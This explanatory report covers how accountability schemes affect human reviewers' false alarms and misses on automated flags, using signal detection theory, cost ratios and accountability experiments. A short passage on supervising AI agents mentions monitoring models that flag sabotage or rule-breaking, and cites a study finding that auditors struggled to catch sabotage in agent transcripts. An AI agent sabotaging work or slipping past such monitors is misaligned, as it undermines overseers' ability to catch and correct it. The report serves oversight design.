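# How accountability for human reviewers of AI flags changes their false alarms and misses

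## Human review of model flags: two kinds of error and what each costs

Companies and public bodies use automated systems to monitor more activity than people could read, including chatbot conversations, social media posts, card payments and the actions of other AI systems. When a system finds something that may break a rule or point to harm, it flags the item for a human reviewer. The reviewer's basic choice is to escalate the flag, which means treating it as real and acting on it, or to dismiss it, which means closing it.

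A reviewer who escalates a harmless item raises a false alarm, and one who dismisses a real case commits a miss. Reducing both errors at once is difficult, because a reviewer who escalates more readily will catch more real cases but also act against more people who did nothing wrong. Some organisations hold reviewers accountable for how they reached a decision, others for whether it proved right, and many for a mix of the two. What reviewers are accountable for may change how many errors they make and of which kind.

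### Where people review flags

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews ChatGPT use. Classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag accounts and conversations. A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer decides whether the user has broken the rules or may commit violence, whether the case needs a more detailed review, or whether it is low risk and can be closed. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a second stage, where staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk to others.

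Users can appeal, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says OpenAI will reverse an action if the appeal succeeds. These appeals can correct only false alarms, because a user who wrongly loses an account has good reason to complain, but nobody appeals a dismissed flag. A miss usually comes to light only if harm follows.

Both errors can be grave when the decision is whether to notify the police. OpenAI's investigators wanted to do so far more often than the company did, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The company pointed to the distress that officers arriving unannounced can cause a young person and their family. But one user it did not report allegedly killed eight people in British Columbia months later. Published figures do not show how often either error happens. OpenAI made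 more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no number of users or conversations to compare them with (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has for years used AI to detect spam and abuse while paying moderators from firms such as Accenture to review posts by hand, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In March 2026 Meta announced that it would cut back on those firms. Some people will still review content, but AI will take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics, according to a company statement quoted in San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*. The Financial Times later reported that AI would replace more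 than 90% of reviewers for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI*. The remaining reviewers will probably see fewer but harder items.

In moderation, unlike in chat safety, other users see the posts and can complain about misses as well as false alarms. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users have contested 165 million moderation decisions under the Act, an EU law on online platforms, and that platforms overturned around 30% of them. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles such disputes out of court, accepts complaints about content that a platform left up as well as content that it removed (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In about 1,400 cases where a platform had left up posts that users reported as hate speech, the body overturned the platform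 70% of the time (Euronews, 2026). Both percentages cover only decisions that people contested because they looked wrong, so neither is an error rate for all decisions, and the uncontested ones may be mostly right.

A newer setting is the supervision of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code with little human help. A monitoring model reads an agent's long, technical log and flags steps that look like sabotage or rule-breaking. A person then decides whether to stop the agent, investigate or let it continue. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) found that no escalation threshold let people who read whole transcripts catch most of the sabotage without also escalating many harmless transcripts.

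### The model's errors and the reviewer's errors

In all these settings, the model can make two kinds of error before a reviewer is involved. A wrong flag is a harmless item that the model flags. An unflagged case is a real case that the model doesn't flag, so no reviewer sees it and it can't count as a reviewer's miss. Reviewers exist largely to stop wrong flags from doing damage. Without a reviewer, a wrong flag leads directly to a wrongful removal. Some Meta employees reportedly complain of this in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, saying that the models blocked or hid harmless posts.

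It is hard to tell from overall results whether the model missed errors or the reviewers failed to correct them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, with separate success rates for the model and the reviewers. At the start, the model flags 80% of the errors it is able to detect, and reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among the flags. The researchers then cut each rate in turn to 60% and counted the jurisdictions that still reached the study's target. When people reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached it with the weaker model and 17 with the weaker reviewers, so a manager who saw only that total could not have told which rate had fallen. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, the counts rose to 25 and 24, respectively.

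In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media found that the teenage version of ChatGPT often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts held conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI sends these alerts when its system and its trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Outsiders can't tell from a missing alert alone whether the model never flagged the chat, a reviewer dismissed the flag, or a reviewer had not reached it yet. OpenAI offered another explanation, that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active.

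The model's settings also determine which items reviewers see. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight configurations of one language model sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into policy topics, and applied the same rule to all of them for referring doubtful answers to a person. The configurations were almost equally accurate (68.2% to 70.3%), but the rule referred 0.9% of answers under one and 41.0% under another. No reviewers took part, so the experiment shows only how their workload would change. Still, a team whose supplier rewrites a prompt could find its queue more than forty times longer, with a different base rate (the share of flagged items that are real cases).

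A reviewer can therefore fairly be held accountable only for decisions on flags that reached the queue. The EU's data protection supervisor says that adding a person to a decision does not in itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use it to deflect accountability for the system (EDPS, 2025).

### Sensitivity and threshold

Even among decisions that belong to the reviewer, a count of mistakes reflects both how well the reviewer tells real cases from harmless ones and how readily they escalate. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI.

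In signal detection theory, each flag gives the reviewer an impression of how serious it is. Real cases look more serious on average, but some look mild and some harmless items look alarming, so the two groups overlap. The simplest version of the theory draws the groups as two bell curves of equal width along a line from weak to strong evidence. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, a unit of spread. The threshold is the point on the line beyond which the reviewer escalates.

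*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training as reasons people fail to notice relevant cues. Fixing any of these can help reviewers tell correct flags from false ones, which allows fewer errors of both kinds. Moving reviewers' decision threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

Both measures come from two rates. The hit rate is the share of real cases that the reviewer escalates, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless flags that the reviewer escalates. The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

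d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The second quantity, c, gives the position of the reviewer's threshold. When c is zero, the threshold is midway between the two curves. The value is positive for a reviewer who wants strong evidence before escalating and negative for one who escalates readily.

The entry on signal detection theory in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of two people who must tell faces they have seen before from new ones. The first correctly identifies 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones, for an average accuracy of 74%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, although the first person's higher average makes their memory seem better. They differ only in c, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second.

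The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so a reviewer with no false alarms in a small sample has no d′ without a standard correction, such as counting half an error. They also assume that the two curves have equal width. When the widths differ, the area under the ROC curve, which plots hit rate against false alarm rate at every possible threshold, is often a more reliable measure of how well a reviewer discriminates.

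Reviewers' error rates can mislead when the algorithm's settings change. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge pairs of face photographs. Some pairs showed the same person, and the others showed two people whom a commercial algorithm would wrongly match at one of three security settings. Confirming a wrong match was a false alarm. The volunteers confirmed 67% of the true matches, 8.5% of the wrong matches from the loosest setting and 21% of those from the strictest. Their d′ fell from 1.81 at the loosest setting to 1.24 at the strictest. The strictest setting lets through roughly a hundredth as many wrong matches as the loosest, so far fewer would survive both checks. But a team lead who looked only at the reviewers' error rate after such a change would wrongly conclude that they had got worse at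 their jobs.

Edakoth and colleagues read the fall in c from 0.46 to 0.18 as a less cautious threshold for the hardest pairs. However, the volunteers saw all the pairs in random order and did not know which setting a pair came from, so they had little chance to adopt a separate threshold for each group. c is measured from the midpoint between the "harmless" and "real" curves. Harder pairs move the "harmless" curve closer to the "real" one, which shifts the midpoint by half the change in d′ and lowers c even if the threshold stays put. Here c fell by 0.28, almost exactly half the 0.57 fall in d′. So when the mix of flags changes, a shift in c is weak evidence that reviewers have changed how readily they escalate.

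### Pricing the two errors

Signal detection theory describes where a reviewer's threshold lies. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which is mostly captured by the cost ratio, the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss.

Suppose a flagged item has probability p of being a real case, a false alarm costs 1 unit, and a miss costs R units. Escalating does harm only if the item is harmless, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Dismissing does harm only if the case is real, so its expected cost is R × p. Escalating therefore has the lower expected cost when p exceeds 1/(1 + R). *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026) derives the same threshold for a system that decides whether a donor kidney stays in the normal allocation order. The researchers counted a miss as half as costly as a false alarm, which puts the threshold at two thirds. The threshold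 is one half when the two errors cost the same, and it falls quickly as misses become more costly.

Medical papers have used the rule in both directions. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* uses the relative harms to set the threshold. If missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, the patient should have the procedure only above a risk of 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* uses the threshold to infer the relative harms. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not below it is implicitly treating a missed cancer as four times worse than a needless biopsy. Review teams' decisions imply a ratio in the same way. If a team regularly escalates flags that it believes have a one in twenty chance of being real, it is acting as though a miss were at least 19 times worse than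 a false alarm, and someone should ask whether the organisation believes that.

Estimates of the ratio are rough. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) cites two for auditors who judge whether a company is solvent. An auditor who passes a failing company as sound can be liable to creditors and shareholders, while one who doubts a sound company can restrict its access to credit. One estimate puts the cost of a miss at about 35 times that of a false alarm, and the other puts it at 10 to 50 times. These figures put the threshold anywhere from 2% to 9%, but even at 9% the auditor would be acting on quite weak evidence.

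The rule also needs an accurate probability, and a model's own score may not be one. Yorke warns that the score in the Prime Minister's Questions experiment was not a calibrated probability of being correct, so answers scored 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time. A team that uses such a score in the formula will set its threshold in the wrong place.

### Two reviewers with the same sensitivity

Suppose a model flags 1,000 items, of which 100 are real cases. Reviewer A catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly escalates 20% of the harmless ones, which makes 20 misses and 180 false alarms. Reviewer B catches 90% and wrongly escalates about 34%, which makes 10 misses and about 310 false alarms. Both have a d′ of 1.68 (0.84 + 0.84 for A and 1.28 + 0.40 for B), so they are equally good at telling real cases from harmless ones, but B escalates on weaker evidence.

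Replacing A with B avoids 10 misses and adds 130 false alarms, or 13 for each miss avoided. B is better than A only if a miss costs more than about 13 false alarms. The table adds a reviewer C, who catches as many real cases as B and raises no more false alarms than A. It gives total costs in units of one false alarm.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses (of 100 real cases) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
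| False alarms (of 900 harmless flags) | 180 | 310 | 180 |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.12 |
| c | 0 | −0.44 | −0.22 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 5 false alarms | 280 | 360 | 230 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 13 | 440 | 440 | 310 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 35 | 880 | 660 | 530 |

C is better than A and B at any cost ratio. The choice between A and B depends only on that ratio. The share of correct decisions is a poor guide, because A gets 800 of the 1,000 right and B gets 680, but a reviewer who dismissed every flag without opening it would get 900.

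If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, dismissing every flag would cost 100, compared with 200 for A and 320 for B. An average flag in this queue has a 10% chance of being real, and at a cost ratio of 1 a flag deserves escalation only if that chance is above 50%, so only the few flags with very strong evidence qualify. When a miss costs more than 9 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold drops below 10%. An unread flag then already deserves escalation, and the reviewer's job is to find good reasons for clearing it. Designers should know whether their team's cost ratio is above or below 9, since it affects what reviewers look for and what they ought to write down.

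Each reviewer's threshold is the best one for some cost ratio, which is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the general formula for the best threshold, c = ln(β)/d′. When correct decisions cost nothing, β is the number of harmless flags for each real case, here 9, divided by the cost ratio. A's threshold is best when a miss is 9 times as costly as a false alarm, and B's is best when it is about 19 times as costly.

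The answer also depends on the base rate. If only 10 of the 1,000 flags were real and both reviewers kept the same rates, B would avoid one miss but raise about 143 extra false alarms, and the break-even cost ratio would rise from 13 to 143. In practice the rates might change, because people tend to behave differently when real cases are rare.

### What a reviewer answers for

Accountability is one of the main tools an organisation has for changing how reviewers decide. Under process accountability, a reviewer answers for how they reached a decision, not for how it turned out. A team lead might check whether the reviewer read the whole conversation, applied the written criteria and recorded reasons. A reviewer who did all of that is not faulted for dismissing a real case. Under outcome accountability, the reviewer answers for whether the decision was right, however they reached it. The lead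 counts the real cases the reviewer dismissed and the harmless ones they escalated, and gives a lucky guess as much credit as a correct decision based on careful reading.

Hybrid accountability judges reviewers on both their process and the correctness of their decisions. A team might base 70% of a reviewer's rating on a check of case notes and 30% on whether the decisions were correct. The weights have to be explicit, or reviewers will guess which part matters, and they may guess differently from one another.

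The effect of each of these on errors is hard to predict. Requiring reviewers to read the whole conversation could sharpen their judgement or just slow them down. Outcome accountability could make them more careful, but if the organisation notices misses and ignores false alarms, it could also teach them to escalate whenever in doubt. Pay rules that weigh the two errors also imply a threshold, even when nobody chose it. In each case, a fall in misses doesn't show on its own whether reviewers have improved. Reviewer A could go from 20 misses to 10 by becoming like C, which is better for everyone, or by becoming like B, which is better only if avoiding 10 misses justifies 130 more false alarms. The main question about any accountability scheme is therefore whether it changes reviewers' sensitivity, their threshold, or both.

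## Choosing what reviewers answer for: their process or their results

Process accountability protects reviewers from being blamed for bad luck, while outcome accountability keeps their attention on correct decisions and lets them choose their own methods. Psychologists have compared the two in experiments since the 1990s. Most early results favoured process accountability, but nearly all came from single laboratory sessions. A ten-month forecasting tournament favoured outcome accountability. Participants in these studies judged strangers' attitudes, the popularity of phones or world events. None of them reviewed flags, so what a review team can learn from the results depends on how closely its task resembles theirs.

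### When having to explain a decision improves it

The psychologists Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the early experiments in 1999 and concluded that accountability of either kind makes people think better only under fairly narrow conditions. People think hardest, and are most critical of their own reasoning, when they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also value accuracy, care more about how people reached a judgement than about any particular result, know the subject reasonably well, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

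Sluga's doctoral dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment* (2021), describes the theory behind this. People want their audience's approval, and they want to avoid mental effort. They can do both by agreeing with the audience if they know what it thinks. Otherwise, they have to think the matter through to anticipate objections from several directions. In one of Tetlock's experiments, people took positions on controversial social issues. Those who knew their audience's views leaned towards them, while those who didn't showed more complex thinking in their private notes.

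The timing of accountability matters too. In another of Tetlock's experiments, people who knew they would have to justify their judgement were less likely to give too much weight to what they read first, but only if they knew before they saw the evidence. People who find out after deciding tend to defend what they have already done. Sluga cites a business simulation by Fox and Staw suggesting that this tendency is strongest when the audience is sceptical and the person's job is insecure.

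Review teams can easily break these conditions. If a lead asks for reasons only after a complaint, the reviewer will probably defend the decision, and reviewers on short contracts have more reason than most to do so. If reviewers know that their lead dislikes escalations, they will probably escalate less. That changes their threshold but not necessarily their sensitivity. Similarly, managers often give higher ratings in staff appraisals when they have to answer to the people they rate.

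Reviewers may also feel answerable to people their lead has not thought of. *Do the Right Thing* describes an advertising agency in which research staff are likely to favour the analytical methods of their supervisors, while creative staff favour empathy and personal judgement. Asking both groups to justify themselves can make each favour its own method more strongly, which makes it harder for them to agree and may not improve their decisions. A review team that mixes former police officers, lawyers and clinicians could split in the same way if each group expects to explain its decisions to its own profession.

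### Laboratory comparisons

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates published one of the earliest comparisons of the two in 1996. In two experiments, participants judged other people's attitudes and gave their answers as probabilities. Some expected an interview about how they made their judgements, and others expected a bonus for accuracy.

People who answered for their process made more accurate judgements than those who answered for the outcome, but their advantage over people who answered for nothing was smaller. In one experiment, process accountability improved calibration, so that things people called 70% likely were true closer to 70% of the time. In the other, it improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to what is true than to what is false. Overall accuracy did not clearly rise in either experiment. Outcome accountability mainly added noise, making judgements vary more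 without following the truth any better.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no advice. They suggested that process accountability makes people use more of the available information. That can hurt as well as help, because their process-accountable participants also gave more consideration to irrelevant information. But Sluga points out that the groups did not differ in how many cues (pieces of information) they looked at for each judgement. If the process-accountable participants did use more information, they probably did so by giving weight to cues that everyone had seen.

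Whether process accountability helps may depend on the task, according to three experiments in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011). Participants played a marketing manager predicting the popularity of phones designed for elderly people, which visibly differed in colour, size, shape and keyboard layout. After each prediction, they saw the phone's actual popularity. The researchers told one group that it would have to justify how it made its predictions, and that only the quality of the argument would count. They told the other group that only accuracy would count. A few participants, drawn at random, could win money based on how well they met their group's criterion.

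In the simple version of the task, which de Langhe and colleagues call elemental, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity, whatever its other features. The process-accountable group predicted popularity better in this version. In the complex, or configural, version, a feature's effect depended on the phone's other features, and the two groups did about equally well.

De Langhe and colleagues explain this by two ways people learn such tasks. In the simple version, people can work out what each cue is worth and add up the values, and they do this more carefully when they have to justify themselves. In the complex version, adding up does not work, and people do better by recalling similar phones they have seen. Process accountability does not change that kind of memory.

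Reviewers can judge some flags by adding up the warning signs, but others depend on how the signs combine. A card payment may look riskier if it is large, comes from abroad and goes to a shop that is new to the customer, and a reviewer can more or less add these up. In a chat, the word "knife" means little if the conversation is about cooking, but a great deal if it appears beside a named person and an address. A reviewer who adds up alarming words will get many such conversations wrong, even if they can justify how they did it.

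Reviews of this research sometimes overstate the results. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, write that outcome accountability improved performance on the complex tasks. De Langhe and colleagues claim only that process accountability lost its advantage on those tasks.

Even the advantage on simple tasks is uncertain. Sluga repeated the simple version at the same university, with mostly business students, after one of the original researchers had checked the materials. Process-accountable participants again predicted better, but the effect was about half as large as the original, and the margin of error included zero. On average, they took less than half a second longer per prediction. Sluga also ran a version in which two of the four features were irrelevant to popularity, much as many details of a flagged conversation are irrelevant to the reviewer's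 decision. This didn't noticeably change the difference between the groups.

Researchers in Berlin and Basel compared process accountability with no accountability. In Berlin, 144 people learned to estimate how toxic pictured bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots, whose effects were multiplied together. Participants made 250 practice judgements and saw the right answer after each one. At 20 random points, one group had to explain a judgement well enough for a stranger to reproduce it. The closer the stranger came to the same judgement, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher. This group did not make fewer errors, or larger ones, than people who explained nothing.

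In Basel, 110 people did an additive version of the same task, the kind on which de Langhe and colleagues had found a benefit. Their judgments of new bugs, made without feedback, were about 11 times more likely if explaining made no difference than if it improved accuracy. Independent raters also scored the quality of the explanations, and the scores correlated only weakly with how well people judged (−0.03 in Berlin and −0.16 in Basel). Team leads who grade reviewers' case notes may therefore be grading mostly how well reviewers write.

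All participants in these two experiments earned points for accuracy, so even the comparison groups had a mild form of outcome accountability. Still, the results fit those of Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, who found that process accountability was better than outcome accountability but not clearly better than no accountability. Explaining decisions may help little, and pressure over results may do some harm. If so, a team could get most of the benefit by dropping its accuracy targets, without asking reviewers to write long justifications.

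Other findings in favour of process accountability are also fragile. Simonson and Staw found that people put less additional money into a failing project when they answered for their process than when they answered for the outcome, but a later team failed to replicate this. A popular explanation for such results is that outcome accountability causes stress. In the only study Sluga knows of that measured stress, Häusser and colleagues found similar levels under both schemes. However, Dalla Via and colleagues used eye-tracking in a study of investment decisions and found that people searched harder for information under process accountability.

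### How process accountability differs at work

Patil and colleagues argue that process accountability in the laboratory is vaguer and more benign than the kind organisations use. In most experiments, participants do not know what their evaluator regards as a good procedure, so they look for the approach that would be easiest to defend to anyone, which tends to make them thorough and even-handed. Organisations usually have written procedures, which a reviewer need only follow. Process accountability may therefore keep a poor procedure in use, because reviewers can defend their work by saying they followed it. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers later found that outcome accountability works better when the prescribed standard does not suit the task.

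Researchers may also treat process-accountable participants in a friendlier way. These participants usually expect an interview about their thinking, which suggests that someone values it, while outcome-accountable participants often get only a bonus and no chance to explain themselves. Small changes of wording may matter too, such as "we ask that you explain" instead of "you will be required to explain". Patil and colleagues think it plausible that some of the benefit of process accountability in the laboratory comes from this more respectful treatment. They don't test the idea, but it fits other research in which people became less creative and less willing to help beyond their duties when an organisation monitored them closely.

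The laboratory results on process accountability are a poor guide for an organisation that holds reviewers to a checklist and records how long they spend on each flag. Its process accountability has neither the vagueness nor the respect of the laboratory version.

Patil and colleagues also cite research showing that managers tend to want outcome accountability for people they distrust, because they assume that results are harder to fake than effort. American liberals favoured strict outcome accountability for corporate personnel managers, and conservatives favoured it for public school teachers. When either group learned that the people they distrusted had manipulated their figures, they mostly took this as a reason for even stricter outcome accountability. Companies that use outside contractors to review flags could likewise choose a scheme based on their opinion of the contractors, with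 little regard for its effect on errors.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested a form of process accountability closer to that of a professional workplace. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 participants competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They were mostly American men, and 94% had completed four years of higher education. They could answer 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before a given date. For each question they answered, they gave a probability and a written explanation, and they could change the probability until the answer was known.

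They all began with 90 minutes of training in guidelines that had improved forecasts in earlier years. The guidelines advised, for example, looking up how often similar events had happened and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned people to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. Some worked alone and others in teams, but this did not noticeably change the effects of accountability.

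Outcome-accountable forecasters had one goal, accuracy, and could choose whether to use the guidelines. They received an accuracy score each time the answer to one of their questions became known, about three times a month. Process-accountable forecasters received a monthly process score and examples of good explanations. The researchers promised them that bad luck on a question would not lower their score. Hybrid-accountable forecasters received both scores, weighted equally.

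The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it measured behaviour. Chang and colleagues searched the data from the previous three years for habits that went with accurate forecasting, and for people working alone they settled on four:

- how many forecasts the person made per question
- how many links they put in each explanation
- how often they clicked on news stories on the site
- how many substantial comments they wrote

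The four counted equally. Forecasters knew roughly how the researchers had built this half of the score, but not which habits it included.

The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on how useful they were to their own forecasting and how well the writer had applied the guidelines. On average, about 11 people rated each explanation, without seeing who had written it or what probability it supported. The researchers corrected for raters who were unusually harsh or lenient. Few review teams could score explanations this carefully, so if this version of process accountability falls short, a less careful one may do worse.

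Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a person gave and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. Someone who gives 75% to an event that then happens scores 0.125, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The accuracy figures in the table are the scores of each group's average forecast.

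| | Process | Hybrid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 609 | 622 | 619 |
| Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | 0.330 | 0.297 | 0.277 |
| Share of readings after which the reader changed their own forecast | 10.6% | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| Retention among people working alone | 78% | 82% | 86% |

The process group's average forecast was significantly less accurate than those of the other two groups. The gap between the process and outcome groups was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and it grew over the season. Chang and colleagues had thought that process accountability might help at first, while people were still learning, but individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate on the early questions.

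The differences were smaller for individuals than for group averages. Over the whole season, process-accountable individuals did slightly worse than outcome-accountable ones on the Brier score and no worse on a second measure of accuracy. Hybrid-accountable individuals did as well as outcome-accountable ones. Because one person usually decides each flag, these smaller differences are the better guide to what a review team could expect.

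The process group's poorer results are puzzling, because forecasters who reported using the guidelines were more accurate in every group, and the process group had the most reason to use them. One possible explanation is that careful people forecast well and also tend to do things like add links, but doing those things for a score doesn't make anyone careful. Review teams that measure how long a reviewer spends on a flag or how many messages they open risk rewarding such habits without making reviewers more careful.

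Feedback may also have contributed to the outcome group's success. Outcome-accountable forecasters could see their accuracy scores throughout the season. Process-accountable forecasters learned how each question turned out, but did not get a detailed breakdown of their scores until the season ended. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of being accountable for accuracy from the effect of seeing one's scores. A review team could try feedback alone by showing reviewers their results without using those results in appraisals.

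More people also dropped out of the process group than the outcome group, particularly among those working alone. If the people who left differed from those who stayed, the two groups may be less comparable, despite the random assignment.

Process accountability did help forecasters share what they knew. After reading a forecaster's explanation, the outside raters changed their own forecasts more often if it came from the process group than if it came from the outcome group. These changes made the raters more accurate about 85% of the time, whichever group the explanation came from.

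The tournament is weaker evidence on whether accountability is better than none. The average forecast of a group without accountability scored 0.411, against 0.282 for a matching outcome-accountable group. But Chang and colleagues describe the assignment once as random and once as not random. They recruited the forecasters without accountability separately, through media coverage, asked less of them on entry, and gave them neither training nor feedback. Training probably explains little of the gap, since untrained outcome-accountable forecasters elsewhere in the tournament did as well as trained ones (0.269 against 0.277). The lack of feedback could explain a lot of it.

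### Errors that the studies did not count separately

None of these results shows whether accountability changes false alarms or misses. A Brier score penalizes the two equally. Someone who gives 80% to an event that doesn't happen scores 1.28, and so does someone who gives 20% to an event that does. In the phone and bug tasks, guessing five points too high also counted the same as guessing five points too low. A group whose average error fell may have improved in both directions, or it may have made many fewer errors of one kind and a few more of the other.

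This is a serious gap for review work. For yes-or-no decisions, the Brier score is twice the share of errors, so reviewer A in the earlier example would score better than reviewer B, and someone who dismissed every flag unread would score better than both. An accuracy score that counts all errors equally sets the cost ratio at 1, whatever the organisation believes it to be, and when real cases are rare it rewards reviewers for dismissing flags.

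Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found better discrimination under process accountability in one of their experiments, which is the closest any of the laboratory results comes to measuring sensitivity. In the other, they found better calibration, which matters when reviewers apply a threshold. At a cost ratio of 9, for example, the threshold is 10%. A reviewer who thinks a flag has a 5% chance of being real, when such flags are real 15% of the time, will dismiss cases that should go forward, even while applying the right threshold. Having to explain their reasoning might improve both reviewers' discrimination and their calibration, but this extrapolates from one pair of experiments, and Sluga found no improvement in calibration. However, Sluga's participants were accountable for their predictions, not for how confident they were in them.

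### Matching the scheme to the review task

The choice should probably depend most on how quick and complete the feedback is. Chang and colleagues think their tournament suited learning from results because forecasters faced more than 130 varied questions, each with a definite answer, and received clear feedback. Reviewing card payments can come close to this, because customers complain about payments the bank wrongly blocked and usually dispute fraudulent ones it let through.

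Reviewing chats for signs of violence is different because appeals reveal only false alarms. Under outcome accountability, reviewers would be judged almost entirely on false alarms and could improve their record simply by escalating less. Process accountability is the safer choice there, at least until the team can find its misses, for example by placing seeded cases (items with known answers) in the queue.

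How quickly the task changes also matters. Chang and colleagues expected standard practices to hold people back when conditions change, and their outcome group's growing lead is consistent with that. Scams and drug sales change too, as conditions in the tournament did. A written procedure may describe last year's scam, and reviewers need a reason to notice that it has stopped working. Where the rules and the behaviour they cover change slowly, reviewers gain less from experimenting, and process accountability keeps decisions consistent across reviewers.

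De Langhe and colleagues offer some support for process accountability when reviewers work with simple cues that add up, though later experiments in Rotterdam and Basel suggest a small benefit or none. When the meaning of one cue depends on the others, having to justify each step seems neither to help nor to hurt. Chang and colleagues add that the more precisely an organisation can specify a procedure, the easier it is to hand the job to an algorithm. As AI systems take over routine reviews, the flags left for people will more often be ones that no checklist adequately covers.

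Some teams need good explanations as much as good decisions. When a first reviewer passes serious cases to a second stage, as at OpenAI, the second-stage staff rely on the first reviewer's explanation. The tournament suggests that reviewers who answer for their process will write explanations that persuade colleagues more often. That is useful if colleagues would otherwise ignore good reasons, but it may also make a mistaken reviewer more convincing.

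Hybrid accountability kept most of this benefit in the tournament, and individual forecasters lost no measurable accuracy. The hybrid approach is a sensible starting point for a team that learns fairly quickly about both kinds of error. Patil and colleagues warn that people with two goals often neglect one of them, although the forecasters showed no visible sign of this. Chang and colleagues tested only equal weights for process and results, and suggest that the balance should depend on the task and on how reliably good process leads to good results. A team that reviews both payments and threats of violence could therefore give results more weight for payments, where it soon learns of its errors, and process more weight for threats.

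## Writing the review rules: errors that come from following them and from departing from them

Most teams that judge reviewers on their process write that process down as a rule, such as "escalate any chat in which the user names a weapon and a person". No rule is right for every flag. A reviewer who follows the rule when it is wrong makes a conformity error, and one who departs from it when it is right makes a deviation error. The form of accountability influences which error reviewers make more often, but whether that leads to more false alarms or more misses depends on the rule.

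### Which errors each kind of accountability encourages

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, compared process and outcome accountability in a cue-learning task, where people predict an outcome from several pieces of information, none fully reliable, and learn over many rounds how far to trust each one. Process accountability encouraged conformity errors, and outcome accountability encouraged deviation errors.

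A written procedure is easy to defend, and it also becomes a habit. In their 2014 review, Patil and colleagues describe how newcomers learn an organisation's practices as the way things are done and eventually apply them without thinking.

Accountability can also lead reviewers to depart from a good rule, which is surprising because people who answer for results should want to use one. The 2014 review cites an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, who gave people a rule for a task with uncertain answers. Those who answered for their accuracy were less likely to use the rule and looked for something better. That can lower accuracy when nobody can remove the uncertainty. Suppose a rule is right for 80% of flags and no reviewer could do better with the same information. Someone who always follows it is right 80% of the time, while someone who departs from it on a random fifth of flags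 is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But reviewers see the rule fail on one flag in five, and those under pressure to get each one right will be tempted to see a pattern in the failures.

Patil, Tetlock and Mellers conclude that the benefits of process accountability depend on how well the prescribed rule works and how much of the uncertainty cannot be reduced. Departing from the rule is not always a mistake. The forecasters in the tournament who were accountable for outcomes did well while free to ignore the guidelines.

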